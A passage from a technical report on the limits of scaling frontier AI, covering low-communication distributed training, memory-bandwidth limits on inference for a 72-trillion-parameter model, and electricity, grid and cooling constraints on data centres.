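Each site processes only a share of the batch, so its gradients are noisier than those computed on the whole batch by one big machine. The sites' copies of the model also drift apart between exchanges. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that in one variant of the method, the greatest disagreement between copies rose from 0.34 to 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1, when local steps increased from 100 to 1,000. In its tests on web text, using models with 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters, fully synchronised training gave the best results.

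Combining the copies also shortens the training step. Douillard and colleagues found that the changes from different learners are almost at right angles to each other, so the average of *M* changes is only about 1/√*M* as long as each one, or about a third as long with eight learners. They corrected for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners, the correction raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and its average vision score from 28.2 to 33.6. But it restores only the length of the step, and the learners' changes may still partly cancel.

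*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) compares this to merging separately trained models, where one model's changes can interfere with another's, and suggests borrowing methods from that field. One result is IsoLoCo, which evens out the strength of the combined update across directions. MuLoCo instead replaces the inner optimiser with Muon, which makes the sites' changes point in more similar directions. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) also adjusts how quickly old gradients fade from the inner optimiser's running averages, to suit the small batch at each site.

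### What the scaling laws predict

Charles and colleagues measured the overall effect by training models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and tuning the settings separately for each. They then fitted curves, known as scaling laws, that predict the loss and the best settings for larger models. Their results for four of the sizes show how much higher or lower the loss was than with conventional training on the same number of tokens:

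| Parameters | 1 site | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

More sites make the model worse at every size, but the penalty shrinks as the model grows. The scaling laws predict that two sites will beat conventional training above several billion parameters. Charles and colleagues tested this prediction by training models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with the settings the laws predicted, and it held. They also found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches than conventional training does, which would help a developer who wants to use more chips at once.

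The advantage in the one-site column comes entirely from the outer optimiser's momentum, since a single site has no other site to exchange data with. A company with fast links could get the same benefit by adding this optimiser to fully synchronised training. Compared with that stronger baseline, two sites are still slightly worse at 2.4 billion parameters, and eight sites are about 1.5% worse.

Closing a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute. In the same experiments, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took 3.4 times as much compute and lowered the loss by 5.4%. At that rate, a developer using eight sites would need about 25% more compute to make up the 1.1% gap to conventional training. Closing the gap for the 550-million-parameter model would take nearly 50% more.

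Epoch AI interprets the results more pessimistically, treating the move from one site to eight as equivalent to dividing compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase reduces it by the same factor, training across 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as a centralised run, and training with 10,000 participants would need six times as much.

That estimate leaves out the improvement with model size. From 90 million parameters upwards, the penalty for eight sites roughly halves each time the model becomes nine times larger. If this trend continued, the penalty would be only about 0.1% for a model with 4 trillion active parameters, as in Epoch AI's design. But that model is more than 1,000 times the size of the largest one behind the trend, and all the models in the table were dense. The trend also covers at most eight sites, and going from four to eight added twice as much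 to the penalty as going from two to four. Douillard and colleagues also saw slightly worse results with 16 learners.

### Training over the public internet

The same methods allow people to pool computers over ordinary internet connections. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek's V3 with conventional data parallelism at that speed would take 5,000 years, because each of the 235,000 updates would take about eight days to send.

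INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect, used DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit values. Its participants trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged data for 7 minutes. Epoch AI puts its ability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time with similar training compute, so training over the internet doesn't seem to have hurt it badly.

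Agora, the system that Avraham and colleagues built at Pluralis Research, splits the model as well as the data. It divides the layers into seven stages, and each participant holds only one, so a home GPU doesn't need enough memory for the whole model. The activations that pass between stages would normally overload a home connection, so Agora compresses them about a hundredfold. Participants who hold the same stage occasionally average a small fraction of their parameters in the background.

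With this system, 330 computers trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Participants joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of available computing power, they processed 63% as many tokens as a centralised group of H100s, and the finished model was only slightly worse than one trained centrally. In tests with a smaller model, quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of participants took part in the averaging.

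This is impressive engineering, but the training run was very small. It took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which a single Rubin chip at 40% utilisation could do in about six weeks.

The largest model trained this way appears to be Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the model was being trained on Templar, a network run by Covenant AI, and the model's developers published a paper on it in 2026. Epoch AI measured Templar's effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At that speed, performing the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra would take 33 years.

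Epoch AI thinks much larger training runs over the internet are technically feasible but are held back by a shortage of computers rather than bandwidth. The compute used in internet runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that rate, a 100-day run would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the Astra estimate.

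### A frontier-scale test

The 5-billion-parameter comparison at Google took about 3 × 10²² FLOP per model, roughly a thirty-thousandth of the Astra estimate. A convincing test would compare the methods at perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer would train the same model with full synchronisation, with full synchronisation plus the outer optimiser, with 8 learners, and with 23 learners, tuning the settings for each. Runs at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP would show whether the penalty keeps shrinking as the scaling laws predict. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could do the arithmetic for each 10²⁶-FLOP run in about a day, so a leading developer could run the test.

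The learners can be close together for most of this test if it reproduces the delays between distant sites, because distance otherwise affects only the speed of training, not the calculation. A shorter run over real links could check the speed. The developer should also train the finished models with reinforcement learning, because two models with the same loss may gain different amounts from it.

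The acceptable penalty for low-communication training depends on the alternative. Full synchronisation adds about 5% to the computing time in Epoch AI's design, so a company that can get the fibre has little reason to accept a worse model just to save bandwidth. Failures are a better reason to use low-communication training. At Meta's failure rate, the simulation implies that 16 learners would get about 1.4 times as much useful work out of 3.7 million chips as elastic training would. Low-communication training would then be the better choice if it needed less than about 40% more compute to reach the same loss. A single campus could divide its chips into learners for the same reason. At the 1.8-fold penalty that Epoch AI's extrapolation implies for 23 sites, low-communication training would make sense only for developers who couldn't get fast links.

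## How memory bandwidth limits a running model

A trained model generates tokens one at a time, and generating each token requires all the active parameters. The small memory inside a processor can't hold a large model, so the processor reads the parameters from the larger memory beside it. As it works through the model, newly read parameters replace earlier ones, so it has to read all the active parameters again for the next token.

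### The roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. The roofline model uses it to give the highest speed a chip can reach:

speed = min(*P*, *I* × *B*)

*P* is the chip's peak arithmetic rate in FLOP/s, *I* is the arithmetic intensity in FLOP per byte, and *B* is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. Memory bandwidth limits the speed at low intensity, so the speed rises linearly with intensity until it reaches *P* at the ridge point, where *I* = *P*/*B*. Above that intensity, arithmetic limits the speed, which stays at *P*.

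By Nvidia's specifications, a Rubin chip performs 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic and reads 19.2 terabytes per second. It therefore reaches peak speed only when it does at least 1,800 or so FLOP per byte read, a threshold called the ridge point. Writing a token for one user takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and a 4-bit parameter is half a byte, so the chip does only 4 FLOP per byte and runs at about 0.2% of its peak. Reading a prompt is much more efficient because the model can process all of the prompt's tokens together. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts prompt processing near or beyond the ridge point.

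To raise the intensity of writing, operators serve many users at once. The chip reads a parameter once and uses it for every user's next token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token for a dense model as

*t* = max(*N* × *s* / *B*, 2 × *N* × *b* / *P*)

where *N* is the number of parameters, *s* the bytes per parameter and *b* the number of users. The first term is the time for reading and the second the time for arithmetic. They are equal when *b* = *s* × *P* / (2 × *B*), or about 450 users on a Rubin chip. Up to that number, extra users slow nobody down, and the cost per token falls in proportion. Beyond it, everyone waits longer and the cost stays the same.

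In practice, serving more requests at once saves less than the increase in requests would suggest. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test on Nvidia A800 chips in which a sixfold increase in simultaneous requests, from 8 to 48, cut the cost per token by a factor of only 2.6.

### The key-value cache

Users can share the parameters, but each has a different text. For every token in that text, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that later tokens use to find relevant information. The chips store these lists in a key-value cache so that they don't have to compute them again. To write a token, they read the whole cache for that user. Its size in bytes is

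2 × *L* × *h* × *d* × *T* × *s*

where *L* is the number of layers, *h* the number of separate keys per token in each layer, *d* the length of each key, *T* the number of tokens in the text and *s* the bytes per number.

In the Nvidia research study *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculate that Llama 3 405B needs 15.75 gigabytes of cache for a user with 64,000 tokens of text. For 32 such users the caches take 504 gigabytes, more than the model itself at one byte per parameter. Each user's cache must also be read, so intensity rises slowly as users are added. With 32 users it is only 42 FLOP per byte for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek's V3, while the study's chip has a ridge point of about 560.

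V3 needs less memory per user than Llama 3 405B because it stores compressed keys and values. By the study's totals, a user with 128,000 tokens needs about 4.3 gigabytes in V3 and 31.5 in Llama 3 405B. According to Erdil, the compression makes this part of the model do four times as much arithmetic, which is worthwhile when the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

### A model with 72 trillion parameters

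The model in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. At 4 bits each, they take up 36 terabytes. Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 chips with 20.7 terabytes of memory and a combined bandwidth of 1,400 terabytes per second. Two racks could therefore hold the model and have 5.4 terabytes left for caches. (Nvidia's own 4-bit format also stores a scale for every 16 values, which would raise the total to 40.5 terabytes and nearly fill both racks.)

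For a single user, the chips read 2 terabytes of active parameters per token. At 2,800 terabytes per second this takes 0.71 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 1,400 tokens per second. Reaching that speed requires spreading every layer over all 144 chips. If each rack holds half the layers instead, the racks work one after the other, and the maximum is 700 tokens per second.

Different users' tokens go to different experts, so a batch uses more of the model than one user does. Each token uses one parameter in 18, so if the router picks experts at random, *b* users need on average a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/18)ᵇ of the experts. The table is calculated as if all parameters belonged to experts and each user had 10 gigabytes of cache, a round figure between those for V3 and Llama.

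| Users served at once | Data read per step | Time per token | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 terabytes | 0.7 ms | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 18 | 23 terabytes | 8.3 ms | 120 | 2,200 |
| 100 | 37 terabytes | 13 ms | 76 | 7,600 |
| 540 | 41 terabytes | 15 ms | 68 | 36,500 |

The first hundred users slow each other down a lot, because together they need nearly every expert. After that, extra users cause little further slowdown until the two racks' memory is full, at 540 users. The arithmetic units are then busy only 6% of the time. If the links between racks were fast enough, eight racks holding one copy of the model could serve about 13,000 users at the same speed, and each rack would produce six times as many tokens. Even then, the chips couldn't reach their peak arithmetic speed. Each token takes 8 trillion FLOP and requires reading at least 10 gigabytes from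 memory, so the intensity can't rise above 800 FLOP per byte, less than half of the ridge point.

### Delays between chips

Actual speeds for one user are well below what the bandwidth allows. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on single chips. An H100 reached 19% to 31% of the speed its bandwidth would permit, while Nvidia's much slower L4 reached 35% to 81%. Fixed delays, such as the time to start each calculation, matter more when the chip reads its memory quickly.

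Combining partial results from many chips adds another delay. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds in a large group of chips. For a model with 100 layers this adds 0.45 milliseconds per token, and the example's maximum for one user falls from 1,400 tokens per second to about 860. Erdil's simple model assumes four exchanges per layer, each taking 2 × (√*n* − 1) microseconds on *n* chips. With 144 chips this adds 8.8 milliseconds per token for the same 100 layers, and the maximum falls to about 105 tokens per second.

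The true figure for Rubin is probably between these two estimates. Erdil based his on older Nvidia software, and Davies and colleagues based theirs on chips with unusually fast connections. In both analyses, faster memory helps less than faster exchanges past a certain point. Erdil also argues that delay already limits how fast a large model can generate text more than memory bandwidth does. In his full model, Llama 3 70B reaches at most 105 tokens per second on the V100, a chip from 2017, and 152 on the H100, from 2022, although the H100's memory is nearly four times as fast.

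### One copy at two sites

Suppose an operator puts half of the example's layers in one city and half in another, 1,000 kilometres away. A signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel between them. For each token, the first site has to send its output to the second and wait for the result before it can start the next token. The round trip adds 10 milliseconds to the 1.4 milliseconds spent reading from memory, so one user gets at most 88 tokens per second instead of 700.

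Splitting every layer between the sites would be far slower. With three exchanges in each of 100 layers, a token would need 300 crossings, which would take 1.5 seconds. A model that reasons for 100,000 tokens before answering would take at least 2.4 minutes in one building, 19 minutes with half of the layers at each site and 42 hours with every layer split.

More fibre wouldn't help. If the model represents each token with 16,384 numbers of two bytes, each crossing carries 33 kilobytes per token. Even at 36,500 tokens per second, the traffic is 1.2 gigabytes per second, about 1/4,000 of what a single pair of fibres can carry. The operator can make up for some of the delay by processing other users' tokens while the first ones are in transit. This keeps the chips busy if there is enough memory for the extra caches, but it doesn't make any one user's answer arrive sooner.

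There is also little reason to split a copy between cities. The 440,000 chips that Epoch AI counted at Colossus 2 in June have about 115 petabytes of memory, enough for a model 3,200 times the size of the example. A running copy can therefore stay within a few neighbouring racks, where a message takes microseconds. Distance slows separate copies much less, because a user's request travels to a distant site only once, not once per token. Epoch AI's 23 sites would have about 51,000 racks of GB200 chips. Three of those racks can hold the example model, so the network could run about 17,000 copies. This estimate does not cover how well the copies could work together.

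### Arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth

Nvidia has increased its chips' arithmetic rate more than their memory bandwidth. In the table, the H100 figures come from Erdil, the B200 (a Blackwell chip) figures come from CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, and the Rubin figures come from Nvidia.

| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Ridge point |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 3.3 terabytes/s | 600 FLOP per byte |
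| B200 | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 8 terabytes/s | 625 FLOP per byte |
| Rubin | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 19.2 terabytes/s | 910 FLOP per byte |

A higher ridge point means that a chip needs more users per copy of the model to keep its arithmetic units busy. But the trend depends on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, the ridge point fell from about 300 for the H100 to 210 for Rubin, because Nvidia used most of the extra circuitry for shorter number formats.

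The bandwidth comes from high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Rubin uses the fourth generation, HBM4. The industry standard for HBM4 specifies 2,048 data connections per stack at 8 gigabits per second each, which gives each stack about 2 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD’s MI450, report claims*. At that rate, Rubin's eight stacks would provide about 16 terabytes per second in total.

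Nvidia announced a memory bandwidth of 13 terabytes per second for Rubin in 2025 and later raised the target to 22, which required suppliers to go far beyond the memory standard. SemiAnalysis reported that the suppliers were struggling and expected the first chips to reach about 20. In the autumn of 2026 Nvidia lowered the specification to 19.2, as *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported on October 31. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* adds that Nvidia cut the speed of the links within a rack by a sixth and left the arithmetic rate unchanged. Rubin now has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell instead of 2.75 times. For the example model, reading the parameters for one user's token takes 0.71 milliseconds instead of 0.63.

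### The shortage of memory

Manufacturers can't make enough HBM to meet demand. SK Hynix, one of Nvidia's suppliers, expects the shortage of memory chips to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company has long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Customers have asked for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply (Nexithon Technologies, 2026, *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029*). SK Hynix benefits when buyers expect a shortage, so the signed contracts are better evidence than its forecast. The contracts are also consistent with a report from August that manufacturers had already allocated much of their 2027 output (Han, 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*).

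The shortage may affect the design of the next chips as well as their number. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes versions of Rubin's successor with as little as 192 gigabytes, a third less than Rubin has. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* that the two suppliers plan to ship eight-layer stacks from the second quarter of 2027. Eight such stacks would hold 192 gigabytes if each layer holds as much as in Rubin's 12-layer stacks. With 192 gigabytes per chip, the example model's parameters would fill 188 chips instead of 125.

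These shortages limit how many copies a company can run and how many users each copy can serve. They hardly affect whether a single copy can run, since the example model needs only two of the tens of thousands of racks in a large network.

### What raises the limit for one user

Faster memory is the most direct way to speed up a model's output. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compares results from an early Rubin rack at the cloud company CoreWeave with the authors' own tests of Blackwell, using DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the Blackwell GB300 when each user received up to 100 tokens per second, and about four times as many at 200. The gap widens because serving each user faster requires smaller batches, in which bandwidth matters more. Nvidia advertises a factor of 10, but that compares Rubin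 with a GB200 running software from 2025.

Sparse models have eased the bandwidth limit more than any change in hardware. A dense model with 72 trillion parameters would read 36 terabytes for each token, while the sparse model in the example reads 2, so one user gets tokens up to 18 times as fast. In a large batch, the saving in parameter reads disappears because the users together need all the experts. Sparsity then reduces only the arithmetic, for which the chips already had ample capacity.

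Storing parameters in fewer bits helps whether a model serves one user or a large batch. Rubin can work with parameters stored as 3-bit positions in small tables of values. Each parameter then takes 3.125 bits, including its share of the table. The model in the example would shrink from 36 terabytes to 28 and speed up in proportion. Ibarra and colleagues caution that the effect on accuracy depends on how well engineers choose the values in the tables.

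Some chips avoid external memory by keeping the parameters in SRAM, the fast memory inside the processor. Nvidia now sells one, the Groq 3. A rack has 256 of these chips and, according to Hashrate Index, reads 40,000 terabytes per second, nearly 30 times as much as a Rubin rack. That is about 156 terabytes per second per chip, close to the 150 that Wccftech gives but twice the figure in Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. A whole rack holds only 128 gigabytes, though, so the example would need 282 racks, and the delays between them, rather than memory bandwidth, would limit its speed.

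SRAM therefore suits smaller models. A model with 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits each would fit in four Groq racks. Davies and colleagues calculate that near-future hardware, including chips with SRAM and denser stacked memory, could give each user 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second with long texts. They find that SRAM is far less economical when users accept lower speeds, and that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms.

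In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, using a rule that leaves its output probabilities unchanged. If the large model accepts each guess with probability *a*, a pass over *g* guesses produces (1 − *a*ᵍ)/(1 − *a*) tokens on average, or 3.4 for five guesses at 80%. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for Llama models. He calculates that speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token and makes Llama 3 70B two-thirds faster.

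Speculative decoding works less well for one user of a very sparse model. Checking five guesses uses about a quarter of the experts in the example, so the chips would read 9 terabytes to produce 3.4 tokens, or 2.7 terabytes per token instead of 2. In a batch of 100 users, the chips already read nearly all the parameters, so speculation gives each user up to 3.4 times as many tokens for little extra reading. It also spreads the delay between distant sites over several tokens. Ignoring the time the small model takes, the copy split between two cities could reach about 205 tokens per second instead of 88. That is still less than a third of the speed it could reach in one building without speculation.

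### What only shares the limit better

Larger batches reduce the cost of each token, but they don't shorten each user's wait. The trade can still be very good. For Llama 3 70B with short texts, Davies and colleagues find that slowing each user's output from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second lets the same hardware produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

Operators also increasingly process prompts on different chips from those that write the answers. When the same chips do both, a long prompt can hold up everyone waiting for the next token. Separating the two lets an operator buy hardware suited to each job, though it doesn't change how much the chips must read for each token. Davies and colleagues note that DeepSeek uses ten times as many machines for writing answers as for processing prompts. Nvidia designed a chip for prompts, the Rubin CPX, with only 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth,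 and SemiAnalysis estimates that its memory costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM.

Prompt processing is also the only part of the work that an operator could easily move to another city. The prompt chips would need to send the finished cache to the chips that write the answer only once per request. A 10-gigabyte cache would take about 2 milliseconds to send over one pair of fibres and another 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres.

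## Can enough electricity be found?

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt training run would add nearly a fifth to that.

### Forecasts and how earlier ones did

In April 2025 the IEA forecast that data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres*. The IEA put their use in 2024 at 415 terawatt-hours, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, so the forecast required growth of nearly 15% a year. Use grew by 17% in 2025, and by 50% at data centres built for AI. The IEA has since raised its forecast slightly,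 most recently in November 2026 to about 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Kitson (2026), *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects faster growth in the United States. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 and will use 649 in 2030, or 11.8% of all US electricity that year. The researchers worked out the number of servers and AI chips in use from past and forecast shipments, multiplied it by the power each draws, and added cooling.

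The laboratory's previous report forecast that US data centres would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, according to Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*. That forecast so far looks slightly high, because use in 2024 was at the bottom of the expected range, mainly because newer data showed fewer GPU shipments. The laboratory now forecasts 464 terawatt-hours for 2028, near the middle of the old range.

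| Forecast for 2030 | Terawatt-hours | Average draw |
|---|---|---|
| World, IEA, April 2025 | 945 | 108 GW |
| World, IEA, April 2026 | 950 | 108 GW |
| World, IEA, November 2026 | about 1,000 | 114 GW |
| US, IEA, early 2025 | about 430 | 49 GW |
| US, Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | 649 (range 521 to 843) | 74 GW (59 to 96) |

The two US forecasts differ by half, which Smith and colleagues attribute to different assumptions about chip shipments. Their own figure may be too high because they assume that every custom AI chip, such as Google's TPU, goes to a US data centre, and they leave out possible shortages of grid power. It is closer to an estimate of what the chips would use if there were enough power for all of them. The largest uncertainty they tested is how heavily the chips are used during inference. They assume 20% utilisation, with idle servers drawing 20% of their rated power,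 and raising both to 30% adds 133 terawatt-hours.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the worldwide capacity of AI data centres alone at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In Epoch's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that US AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030 if growth continues. That estimate allows for growth to slow considerably. The power needed to train a frontier model has doubled every year, and if worldwide AI data-centre capacity did the same, it would reach nearly 1,000 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

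### Power plants, equipment and connections

US electricity generation hasn't grown in decades, but Ostrovsky points out that demand hasn't either, and expects supply to respond once demand rises. Electricity is so cheap compared with chips that in 2023, paying double for it would have raised the cost of buying an H100 and running it for five years by only 9%. AI companies can therefore outbid most other customers, and their bottleneck is the time it takes to get equipment and connections.

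Most new US plants for data centres will burn gas. Kitson reports that the IEA expects gas to provide around 60% of US data centres' electricity by 2030. Orders for gas turbines jumped by 70% in 2025, and manufacturers can't keep up. Transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it again at the site, are also scarce. According to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, buyers now wait four or five years for them, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. Splitting a training run between cities doesn't ease either shortage, because 23 sites need at least as many turbines and transformers as one campus.

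Spreading out does help with the grid itself. Before a new plant or large customer can connect, the grid operator has to study how power flows will change and whether the lines need upgrading. The median US power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005, but the wait has since reached 55 months, according to Works in Progress. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large loads are waiting in such queues, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 of them connect soon. (Many of these projects would never go ahead anyway.)

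A substation or transmission line can carry a limited amount of power, and even the largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts. A 10-gigawatt campus would probably need new transmission lines, while a 400-megawatt site can sometimes use spare capacity on existing ones. These limits are the main physical reason to build in several places.

*Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), an IEA presentation, cites these delays and the shortage of memory and chip packaging as the reasons the agency's forecast for 2030 has hardly changed despite the investment boom. In the US, nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation, according to NYU DRI. Smith and colleagues estimate that US grid connections for data centres would have to grow by 17.4 gigawatts a year to serve demand in 2030. Even the full 12 gigawatts would fall short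 of that, though the two figures may measure capacity differently.

Individual projects can still move fast. OpenAI's site in Abilene had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026 and 0.82 by October. The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a site would reach 10 gigawatts in spring 2029.

### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat. In a modern AI site, liquid coolant circulates through metal plates on the chips and passes their heat to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors. The IEA compares the heat from one server rack to that from 30 gas boilers.

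Warming a litre of water by 10 degrees absorbs about 42 kilojoules, so cooling a 150-kilowatt rack takes a flow of about 3.6 litres a second. If a 1-gigawatt site got rid of all its heat by evaporating water, it would lose around 36 million litres a day. An operator can avoid most of this loss with dry coolers, which blow air over closed pipes, but these coolers need more electricity in hot weather.

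Cooling and other overheads add about 35% to the power that the computers at Colossus 2 can draw. The proportion is roughly the same for a campus of any size, so cooling rarely forces a developer to split a run between campuses. A limited local water supply can force a split if the site relies on evaporative cooling.

### Chips that start and stop together

During training, the chips all compute at once and then may wait for each other's results, so a site's power use rises and falls sharply with every step. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. At Colossus 2 that would be over 600 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized power station produces, and no power station can change its output by that much so quickly.

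Operators put batteries or capacitors between the chips and the grid to absorb swings in power demand. They can also make waiting chips do useless arithmetic, which keeps the load steady but wastes energy. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030.

Spreading a training run over many sites makes the power swing at each grid connection smaller. But in Epoch's synchronous design, all 23 sites would pause at about the same moment, and they are all on the same eastern US grid, so their swings would add up. Overlapping communication with computation would shorten the pauses. Groups of chips that train independently, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, would pause at different times, so their swings would partly cancel.

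### Using less power at peak times

A grid has to be big enough to meet demand on the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year, so it has spare capacity the rest of the time. A data centre that cut its electricity use in those few hours could connect without adding to the peak. Norris, Profeta and colleagues estimated how much new load of this kind the US could take in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025).

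They used nine years of hourly demand data for 22 balancing areas, the regions within which an operator matches supply to demand. To each they added a constant new load *N*, and they assumed that total demand must never exceed *P*, the highest demand the area had already met in that season. If existing demand in an hour is *L*, the new load has to cut its use by

max(0, *L* + *N* − *P*)

Suppose an area has a peak demand of 100 gigawatts and adds 10 gigawatts of data centres. The data centres can run at full power when other customers use 85 gigawatts, but must cut 6 of their 10 gigawatts when the others use 96, to keep the total at 100. Norris and colleagues added up these cuts over the year and divided them by the energy the new load would have used without the cuts. They then found the largest load that kept this share below a chosen limit.

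The 22 areas cover 95% of US demand. Utility Dive reports that they could take 76 gigawatts if cuts are limited to 0.25%, and 126 gigawatts if the limit is 1%. At 0.5% they could take nearly 100 gigawatts, with cuts lasting less than three hours on average, according to Mother Jones (2025). That limit is equivalent to switching off completely for 44 hours a year, but most cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over about 177 hours.

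The method tests whether a region has enough generating capacity, but not whether the lines can carry the power to a particular site or whether plants will be out for repairs when they are needed to supply the new load. The Council on Foreign Relations takes the study to mean that the US could connect about 100 gigawatts without upgrading delivery infrastructure, but the calculation doesn't establish that. Other customers will also want some of the spare capacity. Smith and colleagues calculate from the grid forecast they use that annual US demand outside data centres will grow by 926 terawatt-hours between 2024 and 2030, equivalent to an average load of 106 gigawatts.

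The spare capacity is also scattered. At the 0.5% limit, S&P Global lists 18 gigawatts for PJM (the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest), 15 for its neighbour MISO, and 10 for Texas. PJM's share could power Epoch's run, but probably only if the chips were spread across many points on its network.

Losing 0.5% of computing time would matter little to a developer, since Epoch's design already accepts a loss ten times as large for exchanging gradients. But in synchronous training, a site running at half power holds up all the others, so the software would have to give it less work or drop it for a few hours. Batteries or generators at the site could cover the shortfall instead. Ostrovsky suggests that if cutting electricity use were easy, data centres would already be doing it. The rules for connecting large loads are also unsettled. The US energy secretary has told the federal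 regulator to standardise them, but according to a commentary linked from the Nicholas Institute's *Rethinking Load Growth* page, the proposal leaves many critical questions open.

### Gas, batteries and reactors on site

Developers who don't want to wait for the grid can generate their own power. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects for US data centres, but builders have begun land clearing or construction for only about a fifth of them.

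A data centre that generates all its own power needs more turbines than it would need to meet its average demand, because some will be under repair at any time and the rest have to handle the peaks. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30% to 70% more capacity than the site's demand, so a 1-gigawatt site would require 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines. Because turbines are in short supply, the IEA doubts that building on-site generation is always quicker than waiting for a grid connection. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the US.

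Solar farms are quick to build, but they need storage to power a site through the night. Most batteries run down after a few hours. A data-centre operator recently ordered a battery project with four times the energy capacity of the previous largest, which may help make longer-lasting storage cheaper.

Nuclear power is unlikely to add much by 2030. Technology companies have bought the output of existing reactors, but that mostly changes who pays for electricity the grid already has. Restarting a closed reactor does add supply. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power from a closed reactor of about 835 megawatts at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner plans to restart in 2027. Other agreements are for small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. Under a 2024 agreement with Google, Kairos Power aims to have its first one running by 2030.

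### Local opposition

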